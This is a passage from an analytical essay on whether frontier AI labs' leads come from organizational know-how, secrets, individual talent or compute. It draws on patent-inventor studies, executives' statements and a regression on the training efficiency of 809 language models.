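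In the real data, differences between inventors explained 23 to 29 percent of the variance in patenting, while differences between firms explained only 3 to 5 percent. In computing and information technology, inventors explained nearly 17 times as much of the variance as firms did. The ratio was about six in chemicals, drugs and medical instruments, where people's skills are more closely tied to a firm's laboratories and equipment. Inventors who moved were less consistent with their past record in the first year they patented for a new employer, but their consistency mostly recovered later.

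A later version of the research covers more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies. NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?* reports that it found inventors' human capital to be five to ten times as important as firms' capabilities. The study also concluded that innovation strategies based on strong firm-specific capabilities are rare and unlikely to last. If this holds for AI labs, organizational capital can't explain much of their leads.

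Liu, Mao and Tian (2023), in *The role of human capital*, found a similar result with 204,678 inventors at 5,722 firms. Inventors were six to eight times as important as firms in explaining the number of patents and how often others cited them. But the two were about equally important in explaining whether inventors explored unfamiliar areas or built on what they already knew. Liu and colleagues count everything that isn't human, including physical assets, as "organizational capital", so even the small effect they attribute to firms is not all know-how.

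### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. The inventor studies explain why one person patents more than another, whereas a lab's lead is a difference between whole organisations. Suppose inventors account for 25 percent of the variance in individual output and firms for 4 percent. If each firm has n inventors chosen at random, their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out, and the variance of their average skill is only 25/n. With more than about six inventors per firm, firms' capabilities account for more of the variance between firms than their inventors' average skill does. With 100 inventors, they account for 16 times as much.

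Firms don't recruit at random. Both sets of researchers found that strong inventors tend to join other strong inventors, so average skill varies more between firms than this calculation implies. A frontier lab that attracts the best people in the field could be ahead for that reason alone.

*Decomposing the Drivers of Innovation Performance* (2026) measured the performance of firms instead of individuals, and the order of importance changed. The business unit accounted for 32.6 percent of the differences, star inventors for 11.5 percent, the parent corporation for 5.5 percent and the area of technology for 1.9 percent. But the business unit's share probably reflects the skill of its other inventors as well as its organization.

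The model that Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues used also has no term for teams. If two inventors move together and stay productive, it attributes their output to individual skill, even if each would have done worse alone. It needs several years of patents from each inventor, so someone who changed employers and then stopped patenting may not be in the data. Both problems could make know-how look more portable than it is. The researchers note that inventors don't move at random, but they could not say which way this would bias the results.

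### Invention or production?

The evidence on inventors is most relevant to AI research if a lab's main task is coming up with good ideas. One researcher can think of a better way to train a model, test it on a small scale and take it to a new job. The high ratio in computing also suggests that talent matters more there than in fields with expensive laboratories.

But a frontier lab differs from a typical software company. Its researchers need huge numbers of chips and a lot of internal software to test their ideas, so in this respect they are more like chemists who depend on a particular laboratory. A patent is usually the work of one person or a small team, but a frontier lab is closer to a car plant. Many teams contribute to each model, and a mistake in the data or the training code can spoil everyone else's work. Patent counts also don't measure whether a company can turn its inventions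 into a good product.

The choice of which ideas to test depends partly on individual researchers, who propose experiments, and partly on the lab, which decides which experiments get computing time. Research directors at the investment banks similarly decided how analysts should use their time. Liu and colleagues' result for innovation strategy suggests that the employer matters more for this kind of choice than for the number of inventions.

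The inventor studies are therefore probably a good guide to who finds a new method, but a poorer one to which lab trains the best model. If one new method is worth more than all the work of combining existing ones, individuals could still decide which lab that is. No comparable study has followed AI researchers between labs and measured their contribution to the models.

### What each view predicts about hiring

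Each view predicts a different outcome for a lab that hires people from the leader. The table assumes that the lab has enough chips and competent engineers.

| Where the leader's know-how lies | A rival hires researchers one at a time | A rival hires a whole team | A departing team founds a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete secrets | Catches up after one well-informed recruit | Gains little more than from that one recruit | Matches the old lab's methods almost at once |
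| Individual skill | Gains a little with each good recruit | Gains the sum of the members' skills | Is as good as the people it took |
| Teams | Gains little until former colleagues are together again | Gains a lot in the team's own area | Is strong at once in the areas the team covered |
| The firm as a whole | Gains little, and recruits do worse than before | Gains somewhat more, but its own systems hold the team back | Starts behind and needs years to build its own routines |

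A rival that hires part of a team can get much less than a proportional share of the team's value. Suppose that half of a ten-person team's value comes from individual skill and half from its 45 equally valuable pairs of colleagues. A rival that hires three members gets 30 percent of the skill but only three of the 45 pairs, or about 18 percent of the team's value. With five members it gets 36 percent, and with eight it gets 71 percent. If only individual skill mattered, the figures would be 30, 50 and 80 percent. Later recruits are worth more than early ones if teams matter, but less if the rival mainly wanted a secret that the first recruit already knew.

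The leader's progress after people leave also helps show what its lead depends on. If it depends on secrets, the leader should not slow down, because it still has a secret after someone reveals it. If it depends mostly on individual skill, the leader loses roughly what the rival gains. If the know-how lies in the firm, the leader can replace the people who left and continue much as before, as the car plant did with its new shift.

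How soon a rival improves after hiring someone helps to show whether the recruit brought secrets or skill. A recruit can explain a training method in the first week, and the rival should see the benefit in its next model. Skill would take longer to help if the recruit first has to learn unfamiliar systems and win the trust of new colleagues. The analysts who moved between similar banks needed two years to recover, and some recruits may not stay that long. Of the analysts who changed banks, 36 percent left their new employer within three years and another 29 percent in the following two.

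A new lab founded by a departing team is the hardest case to interpret. It has no existing staff to resent the newcomers and no old habits to change, both obstacles when GM tried to spread Toyota's methods. If the founders include managers, researchers and engineers who have worked together for years, they may bring a working part of the old organisation with them. Quick success would then fit every view in the table except the strictest version of the last one. Slow progress by a well-funded lab with an experienced founding team would be more informative, because it would count against both secrets and individual skill as explanations for a lab's lead. Meta's hiring, Anthropic's founding and SpaceX's staff losses offer partial tests.

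## The argument that lab leads are organizational capital, and the rival views

The argument for treating AI labs' leads as organizational capital has four premises:

1. Labs with similar training compute and access to the same published research get different results.
2. These differences last longer than a single idea takes to spread.
3. A rival can't close the gap by obtaining one document or hiring one employee.
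4. Organizational capital explains this pattern better than secrets, compute or luck.

Data on labs could in principle show whether the gaps exist, how long they last and whether they persist after a leak. Determining which explanation is best is harder, and organizational capital could be the wrong one even if the gaps are just as the argument describes.

### What would refute each premise

The differences between the labs' results might disappear if we could count all the inputs behind them, including compute, staff and data. Organizational capital would then have nothing to explain. Some models do seem to have been trained inefficiently. A commenter on MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress mentioned a widespread belief that Meta and xAI used more compute on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 to make up for poor efficiency. But outsiders can't rule out differences in unmeasured inputs, such as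 compute for experiments. As Kaplan explains, OpenAI and then Anthropic published charts in late 2026 of how their pretraining loss had fallen. These charts plot loss against time, not compute, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect any gains from reinforcement learning.

How long an idea takes to spread depends on whether we count from its discovery or from the release of a model that uses it. Buck and Anders say in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that OpenAI had the method behind its reasoning model o1 by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months. Other labs followed within months of the release. A single secret can therefore account for a lead of about a year, and the premise fails if labs' leads are usually shorter than that.

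A lab could also hold a longer lead by finding a series of ideas, each arriving just as the previous one spreads. If five labs were equally likely to find each important idea, the lab that found one would have a (1/5)³, or 0.8 percent, chance of also finding the next three. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation if one lab kept finding them, but the lab might owe its success to a few gifted people as easily as to its organisation. A later section covers how long leads have lasted.

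A rival that caught up soon after one leak or one hire, without adding compute, would refute the premise about documents and employees. Failure to catch up is weaker evidence, because a lead made up of thirty separate secrets wouldn't transfer through one document, although it might through a stolen copy of all the lab's files. To rule out secrets as the explanation, we would need a rival that still fell short despite having enough chips and most of the leader's written knowledge. The companies that hired talent from leading labs, which a later section covers, come closest to such a test.

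The remaining premise depends on what else could explain the gaps. If compute explains them, a rival that acquires as many chips should catch up after a training run or two. If luck does, the order of the labs should change often. If secrets do, a lab should stay ahead only while its security holds. Organizational capital implies something more unusual, that a lab should slow down after a bad reorganization even if it keeps its chips, its files and nearly all its staff. If labs could reorganize at will without losing ground, that would count against the comparison with organizational capital.

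### The case for secrets

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, so many companies had fairly good models and the differences came mostly from how much money each had raised. Leading labs had since stopped publishing, so he expected a few American labs to move far ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked. He predicted an advantage equal to 10 to 100 times as much compute. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that is a lead of 15 to 31 months.

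The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones has been much smaller in 2026, at an average of four months. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because he also thought that the labs' security was terrible. We would expect a small gap if the secrets had leaked, but also if there had never been many. He also estimated that dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of any one breakthrough, while more need only the general idea. This fits the know-how view better, because if the details take dozens of people to use, a single conversation probably won't transfer them all.

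The secrets view has some historical support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a huge improvement to the transformer, which replaced an older network design in 2017 and 2018. It also describes a mistake that the field corrected only in 2022, with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. Anyone can state that correction in a sentence. But Google published the transformer, and Buck and Anders point out that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla result before Google DeepMind published it. Three leading labs therefore had the same valuable secret, which would have helped them against outsiders but not much against each other.

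Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that among the labs' algorithmic secrets "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, and asking for the American government's help against industrial espionage, especially by China. He added that people were surely trying to steal these secrets and might be succeeding.

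Amodei didn't explain the figure, but we can work out what it might mean for a lead. Suppose a secret saves a lab $100 million on a $1 billion training budget. A rival without it needs $1 billion to do what the lab does with $900 million, so the lab is 1.11 times as efficient. With the formula from earlier and g = 6, that is a lead of about three weeks. Ten such secrets, if their effects multiply, make the lab 2.87 times as efficient and put it seven months ahead. If a spy stole one of the ten for the rival, the rival would still be more than six months behind. A secret can therefore be worth $100 million without determining who is ahead, and several together can produce a lead of the size we see.

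### The case for know-how

On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, the host, Stripe co-founder John Collison, reminded Amodei of the remark about $100 million secrets and asked how a lab could keep a commercial lead if its staff could leave with them. Amodei replied that this was true of some things, but that more depends on know-how and the ability to build complex objects as the field matures. Other labs soon rediscover or hear about simple ideas, such as a change to one element of the transformer. He thought a lab could defend its position better with things that are hard to engineer, tedious to do or dependent on a knack, which he called "more collective things that are more difficult to leak".

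The two statements are consistent once we separate how valuable a secret is from how long it stays valuable. A few lines of code can be worth stealing today even if every lab will have them in six months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of AI security. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They also range in size from a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, and the larger ones are harder to steal. On this reading, a lab benefits from its current secrets this year but relies on its know-how to find and use the next ones.

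Amodei also had a different incentive on each occasion. A company that wants government protection has reason to emphasise how easily a spy could rob it, and a company that needs investors has reason to say that competitors can't easily copy it. He gave no figures for either claim. His account of Anthropic's own practices is better evidence, because those practices are a burden on the company. Anthropic tells staff certain things only if they need to know them, which makes sense if secrets matter. It also works hard to keep its staff, and he said it had the highest retention rate of any AI company. Trying to keep staff makes sense on either view, since a departing researcher can take secrets and also leaves a gap in a team.

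Amodei has made a third claim that seems to leave little room for either. In early 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter very little. In his view, the important factors are the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at large scale, and methods that keep the calculations numerically stable.

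If Amodei's hypothesis is right, a rival needs no special insight to catch up, but it may still need know-how. A lab can't simply buy broad, clean data or a stable training run, and it may waste far more compute than another lab using the same approach. The hypothesis is about which general approach works, whereas a lead of a few months may depend on how well each lab carries it out. The hypothesis does support compute as a rival explanation, as do Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute.

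DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, is a difficult case for the know-how view. Amodei said at the CFR event that it was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He thought its overall spending was roughly in line with that of American labs, but it still built an organisation that could do similar work in another country with restricted access to chips. So know-how may not be very hard to develop independently, even when it is hard to transfer.

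### The view that labs have little of either

By about 2022, outsiders were asking whether know-how, internal tools and relationships with other organisations would protect OpenAI and DeepMind from a well-funded newcomer. Sceptics pointed to EleutherAI, a group of talented amateurs who, with almost no funding, had trained a model with 20 billion parameters. The group had also introduced a simple change to the transformer that Google also used in PaLM, one of the largest models of the time. Anthropic had built its systems for training large models in less than a year.

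Neither example is decisive. PaLM was more than 25 times as large as EleutherAI's model, so the amateurs had shown only that they could train a good model, not a frontier one. Anthropic's founders had done the same work at OpenAI, so their speed could mean either that the know-how was easy to rebuild or that they had brought it with them. Even one of the sceptics expected established labs to gain larger advantages as the field became more complicated.

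In Buck and Anders's essay, Buck, the narrator, guesses that working at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, would teach him as much about making AI go well as seeing now what he would otherwise learn in 2.5 months. The lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer. He considers algorithms and model designs the least important part of what insiders know. He also doubts that the labs have much valuable secret know-how, since open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data.

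The estimate is lower than it would be for most people, because Buck talks to lab researchers all the time and sometimes hears leaks. It also measures information useful for safety research. A trick that cut training costs by a third might be worth almost nothing to him and a great deal to a competitor. The essay mentions a weakness in the comparison with open-weight models. Their developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so they may be further behind in their methods than in their models' abilities.

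Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment also suggest that competitors could learn something from the removed material. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and a cautious company might remove far more than a rival could use.

Organizational capital could explain a lab's lead even if insiders know little that outsiders don't, as it did for Toyota, whose methods were well known. If a lab stayed ahead with few secrets, its advantage would have to come from something other than information, such as compute or the way people worked together. The small gap between leading labs and open-weight models is a better objection to organizational capital, because it casts doubt on both secrets and know-how. If followers are only a few months behind, and distillation isn't hiding a larger gap, there is little lead to explain.

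### What the know-how would consist of

"Know-how" could become as vague as Foss found "routine" to be unless we say what a good lab does better than a poor one. Labs keep the structure of their training teams secret, so the most detailed public accounts come from people who have trained models elsewhere and know researchers at the labs. One is Nathan Lambert's *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in Interconnects. Lambert worked on Tülu 3, a project at the research institute Ai2 to improve existing models through post-training, the stage after pretraining.

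A lab first has to choose which experiments to run, because it doesn't have enough chips to test every idea and nobody knows in advance which ones will work. Lambert thinks the people training the models have to pass information about this up to the managers. Labs get into trouble when a senior person insists on a technical approach that the experiments don't support. The approach sometimes works anyway, because so many techniques do, and that makes the habit hard to break. A good research director also learns whose hunches tend to be right, and who is careful enough that a negative result means the idea was bad. This knowledge is close to what Prescott and Visscher meant by organizational capital.

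Researchers then test the ideas on small models, and these tests can make up most of the experiments. In Tülu 3, about 80 percent of experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and finished within a day on 8 or 32 chips. Another 19 percent used a 70-billion-parameter model and took two or three days on 32 or 64 chips, so the largest of them used at least six times as many chip-days as any of the small ones. Only a handful used a 405-billion-parameter model, with 256 chips each for several days. In just over four months, the team evaluated about 1,000 models, including versions of its own and some competitors' models.

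Small experiments save compute only if the results hold for larger models. Lambert found that they usually did in post-training, and that switching to a different base model caused more trouble than moving to a larger one. Results may carry over less reliably in pretraining, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of some methods depends heavily on scale. Judging the results is also harder at a frontier lab. Tülu 3 aimed to improve about ten evaluation scores, whereas a frontier lab may have hundreds, and a change that raises some will lower others. According to Lambert, nobody has yet established the best way to handle these tradeoffs.

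The next step is to combine many teams' changes in one model. A lab does only a few large pretraining runs a year, so an improvement that misses one may wait months for the next. A small group makes the final decisions about the model's design and data, and Lambert thinks adding people cannot speed this up. The lab can easily expand the teams that collect data or write evaluations, but then the small group has more proposals to consider. He warns against including someone's work just so they can say they contributed, and against letting teams force their way into an important project. Organisations that do these things can produce a lot of good research and still fail to produce a good model.

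*The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) explains why the pieces are hard to separate. Raffel's five camps work on the model's design, the pretraining data, post-training, the engineering, and the instructions and documents users give the finished model. He thinks many frontier labs have a partly isolated team for each of several camps, and jokes that each camp believes its own work matters most. He suspects that this arrangement, though convenient, slows progress. For instance, the people who filter the pretraining data should know which abilities the post-training team hopes to bring out later.

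Suppose the data team removes long, messy records of programmers fixing errors because small models trained without them score better. The post-training team then finds that it can't teach the large model to fix its own errors. Each team made a sensible choice by its own measures, and the lab notices the problem only if the two teams talk. Complementarity of this kind made Toyota's methods hard to copy one at a time. It would protect a lab's lead less if teams as separate as those Raffel describes can still make excellent models.

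Protecting secrets can get in the way of this cooperation. Lambert advises labs to avoid information silos so people can build quickly on each other's successes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments, in which each person sees only part of the work, the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, and Amodei said that Anthropic already uses them. A lab should accept less cooperation if its lead depends on secrets, but compartments could slow down a lab whose lead depends on teams sharing what they learn. Amodei argued that Anthropic avoids the problem by being very open about everything else, so that staff trust it when it keeps something secret.

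Data and reinforcement learning need a different kind of judgement. For reinforcement learning, a lab builds environments, which are sets of tasks with simulated tools and a way of scoring the results. Amodei told Patel that labs began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and then added many other kinds of task. The aim is to make the model better at tasks it has never practised, so the lab has to guess which environments will do that. A rival can buy environments from companies that specialise in making them, but it still has to decide which ones to use. Lambert thinks that most of the working hours on a training project probably go into data, and that the biggest obstacle after compute is a shortage of people willing to keep running new data experiments.

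Feedback from users can improve these guesses. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that many models seem good at coding but not in the ways that matter in practice. Anthropic's own programmers use its coding tool, Claude Code, every day, and when one notices a weakness, the lab can work on it in the next model. This internal feedback mattered more before the tool had millions of outside users. Any lab whose engineers use its models can do the same, so only a lab that passes the information on unusually well would gain a lead from it.

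All these activities compete for chips, and somebody has to decide who gets them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public needs to know about a lab's progress. The decision can also strain relationships among staff. A researcher whose project loses its chips has to believe the managers judged it on the evidence and will give her next idea a fair chance. If she thinks the most powerful director always wins, she has a reason to exaggerate early results, and staff are likely to lose the habit of reporting bad results early.

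Tülu 3 also gives a rough idea of how much time a lab saves when its team is already working together. Lambert estimated that the project would have taken about a month less, a reduction of nearly a quarter, if the same team had been working on the same goal all year, because getting started takes a lot of time. This is one person's estimate for one project, but a new lab with equally good people would lack this sort of advantage.

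Another of Lambert's estimates gives less support to the organizational capital argument. More than 20 people developed Tülu 3, but he thought that two to four focused engineers could apply its approach once the team had written it down. He wrote that pushing the frontier generally takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Much of what the team learned was therefore not tacit, and a thief who obtained equally thorough notes from a frontier lab might save a lot of work. The notes would help less with the next model, and the thief would also need plenty of compute, which Lambert considers the largest factor in success.

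## How much AI developers differ in efficiency

The organizational capital argument depends on labs with similar compute getting different results. The largest test so far is a regression by Mertens and colleagues on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in the models' scores came from compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer, and the individual model.

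The scores are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and are adjusted so that pure guessing earns zero. Most of the models are open-weight, and their scores come mainly from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. In the earlier regression equation, the compute coefficient β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds of a model's score, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. The developer effect νⱼ compares each of ten major developers with a group of small ones.

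Compute and developer are correlated because some companies release mostly large models. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution to the regression's fit over every order in which the factors could be added.

| Source of the differences in scores | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
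| Shared progress | 3% | 5% |
| Developer | 18% | 14% |
| Individual model and everything else | 47% | 36% |

The developer accounts for a real but modest share in both samples. This kind of comparison favors compute because compute varies so widely, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th.

### From a coefficient to an efficiency advantage

The earlier conversion, M = 10^(νⱼ/β), turns a developer effect into a multiple of compute. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282 and β is 0.789, so M is 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3. DeepSeek got as much from its compute as a small developer would have got from 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which gives an M of about 60. The last column of the table shows the range from adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, with β held at 0.789.

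| Developer | Effect | Standard error | M | Approximate 95% range for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9 to 56 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 2.3 to 22 |
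| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8.2 |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are close to useless. OpenAI could have been anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to 550 times more efficient. These companies don't publish their compute, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Any error in those estimates also makes the efficiency results wrong. If Anthropic's true compute was a third of the website's estimate, its M would be about 26 instead of 8.7. The website could well have made an error like this, because Anthropic says outsiders usually overestimate its compute.

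The table also leaves out uncertainty in β, which has a standard error of 0.192. If Microsoft's effect stayed the same, M would be about 230 with β one standard error lower and 27 with β one standard error higher.

Even the precise estimates don't show which labs are ahead. Microsoft's M is 27 times DeepSeek's, which would be a 22-month lead if efficiency grew sixfold a year. Yet when Mertens and colleagues removed the models with guessed compute, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3.

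This is probably because Microsoft was good at making small models. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression separately on the smaller and larger halves of the major developers' models. Microsoft was about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the smaller half, but only 1.3 times as efficient in the larger half. In the larger half, OpenAI was 4.2 times as efficient as DeepSeek and Anthropic 2.4 times, equivalent to leads of about ten months and six months. These leads look much closer to the ones we observe, though they still depend on guesses about compute.

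### What a developer effect includes

Mertens and colleagues call the developer effect "secret sauce" and give fine-tuning methods, high-quality data, teacher models and engineering excellence as examples. Only some of these are organizational capital. A teacher model, for example, is a stronger model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation, and any lab with access to one can do the same.

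Distillation can make a developer look far more efficient than it is. Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 percent, with only 10^21.4 operations. That is about enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. The figure seems to leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Similarly, Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger models. Nvidia and Microsoft, the two developers with the highest estimated efficiency, therefore both benefited from compute that the study doesn't count.

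Data can have a large effect too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over those years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Frontier labs use about ten million times as much compute, so the ratio between the two gains may be different for them. If two labs differ in the quality of their data, the regression includes the resulting difference in efficiency in the developer effect. By the three tests from earlier, the ability to keep producing better datasets might be organizational capital, but a finished dataset is not, because a thief could copy it and use it elsewhere.

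A developer can also score well by preparing its models for the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the study with hard mathematics problems, the estimated gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and models from the same developer differed far more in efficiency. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Doing so may make business sense, but the resulting scores are little help in judging how efficiently a developer produces general capability.

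Post-training adds further variation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined thousands of public models and found that two teams with the same budget can produce models with very different capabilities because of what they do after pretraining. The differences could come from skill, better data or a different aim for the product.

The developer effect also leaves out engineers' skill at keeping chips busy, because it is based on the number of operations in a training run, not the time the chips took to perform them. A lab that kept its chips busier would train more cheaply without looking more efficient in the regression. Google used 46 percent of its chips' theoretical capacity when it trained PaLM in 2022, and Meta used 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The omission is probably small, since published figures for large runs between 2019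 and 2025 range only from 30 to 55 percent.

### A tenfold gap between similar models

Comparing models of similar design might get around some of these problems. DeepMind's Gopher models, trained in 2021, reportedly matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. None of the three families used distillation, and no method in the Gopher paper obviously accounts for the gap. Gopher did this even though DeepMind divided its compute between model size and training text in a way that researchers later found wasteful. On the face of it, DeepMind knew something in 2021 that the other two teams still didn't know in 2023.

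But the papers describe one obvious difference, the training data. DeepMind's collection contained about 2.1 terabytes of books, and books made up 27 percent of the text Gopher was trained on. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were trained on the Pile, a public collection with about a twentieth as much text from books. DeepMind also had 2.7 terabytes of news articles. Google's scanned books could be the main advantage, and a rival with access to them could copy that advantage.

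The gap may also be smaller than it looks. HellaSwag scores depend heavily on whether the scoring program adjusts for the length of each answer, so the comparison is fair only if all three families were scored the same way. Someone would need to train a model with Gopher's recipe on the Pile, or with Pythia's recipe on DeepMind's books, to find out how much of the gap came from know-how. Until then, the comparison shows how hard it is to identify the cause of an efficiency gap, but it is weak evidence for organizational capital.

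### Differences within one developer

Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency. Among models from the ten major developers, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th, after allowing for developer and release period. With equal compute, if the less efficient model scored 50 percent, the more efficient one would score 78 percent.

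A firm's know-how helps some of its models much more than others, possibly because the know-how belongs to the team that trained a particular model rather than to the firm as a whole. In ordinary firms, know-how can likewise belong to a single plant, and the food company's best unit was twice as productive as its worst after adjustments.

The comparison with plants is limited because the food company's units made nearly identical products, while a developer's models differ on purpose. A model for writing code may do badly on a general knowledge test even if its developer made no mistakes. A developer effect is also a single average over two and a half years. If a lab improved faster than the field, its early models will look inefficient and its later ones efficient, even if the lab was consistent at any given time. The models also aren't independent, because the 211 base models for which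 Mertens and colleagues found training data sizes account for 770 entries on the leaderboard.

Luck could also explain some of the variation, and it could put a lab ahead just because it trained more models. Suppose that efficiency within each developer follows a bell curve with the 41-fold spread, and that the spread is entirely luck. Two labs have the same average efficiency and use the same compute for every model, but one trains ten models and the other three. The first lab's best model will typically be about 2.7 times as efficient as the second lab's best. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this is a lead of nearly seven months.

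So the 41-fold spread doesn't refute organizational capital, but it makes a developer's average less informative about its best model. A better test would compare flagship models that one lab trained for the same purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a possible example. Based on the regression's coefficients, GPT-4.5 got only about a quarter as much from its compute as we would expect of an OpenAI model released at that time. If the estimate of its compute is roughly right, OpenAI trained an inefficient flagship despite having a leading lab's know-how.

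### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

| Contribution | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
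| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

GPT-4.5 used an estimated 10^27.6 operations of compute, about 5,000 times Llama 2's 10^23.9. The exponents differ by 3.7, and multiplying that by 0.789 gives the 2.9. Compute alone therefore predicts a larger improvement than the one that occurred. The share of the top model's performance that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute rose from 77 to 88 percent.

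The result depends heavily on the two models at either end. If OpenAI used a tenth as much compute as the website guessed, the contribution of compute falls to 2.1, which is still most of the increase. The starting point is also too low. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a common estimate of its compute is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Starting from GPT-4, compute grew about 200-fold, not 5,000-fold.

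Mertens and colleagues repeated the calculation without the guessed figures, which made DeepSeek V3 the final model. Compute again made the largest contribution, at 1.5. But the four contributions add up to 1.2, the appendix gives a total of 2.5, and the two scores imply about 1.8. The check supports the general conclusion, but compute's exact share is unreliable because these totals disagree.

Other evidence also suggests that compute limits what developers can do. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimated the best performance that developers could reliably achieve with a given amount of compute. This limit stayed stable over time for most tasks, with mathematical reasoning the main exception. This suggests that better methods mostly helped developers get closer to the limit and did little to raise it, at least for publicly released models.

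Compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the rise in the best score over time, not 80 to 90 percent of one frontier lab's lead over another. Suppose two labs each train a model with 10²⁶ operations and one is four times as efficient. Compute explains most of the progress both have made since 2023, but none of the gap between them. The finding is a stronger argument that a small lab is unlikely to catch up through cleverness alone.

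### Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominate

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in the past few years. Kaplan thought a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

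Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below that level, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the statement covers only most of them.

If the guess of 10^27.6 is right, some Claude models advanced the frontier about a year after GPT-4.5 with less than a fortieth of its compute. Otherwise, the most important data point in the MIT study's frontier calculation is wrong. Either way, this weakens the case that labs stay at the frontier by using more compute per training run.

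Anthropic's other figures show how much a lab can gain after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the MIT study, scored 137 on the same index, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 despite a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5.

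These examples support Kaplan only in part, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and Anthropic did not publish the exact amount for each model. Kaplan was also arguing about policy. Some American laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. Evidence that compute is a poor guide to capability supports the lower threshold, though it would be strange for Anthropic to understate the importance of its own chips.

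### How both could be right

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares. If compute grows C-fold and efficiency grows E-fold, then the share of the growth in effective compute that comes from compute is

ln C / (ln C + ln E)

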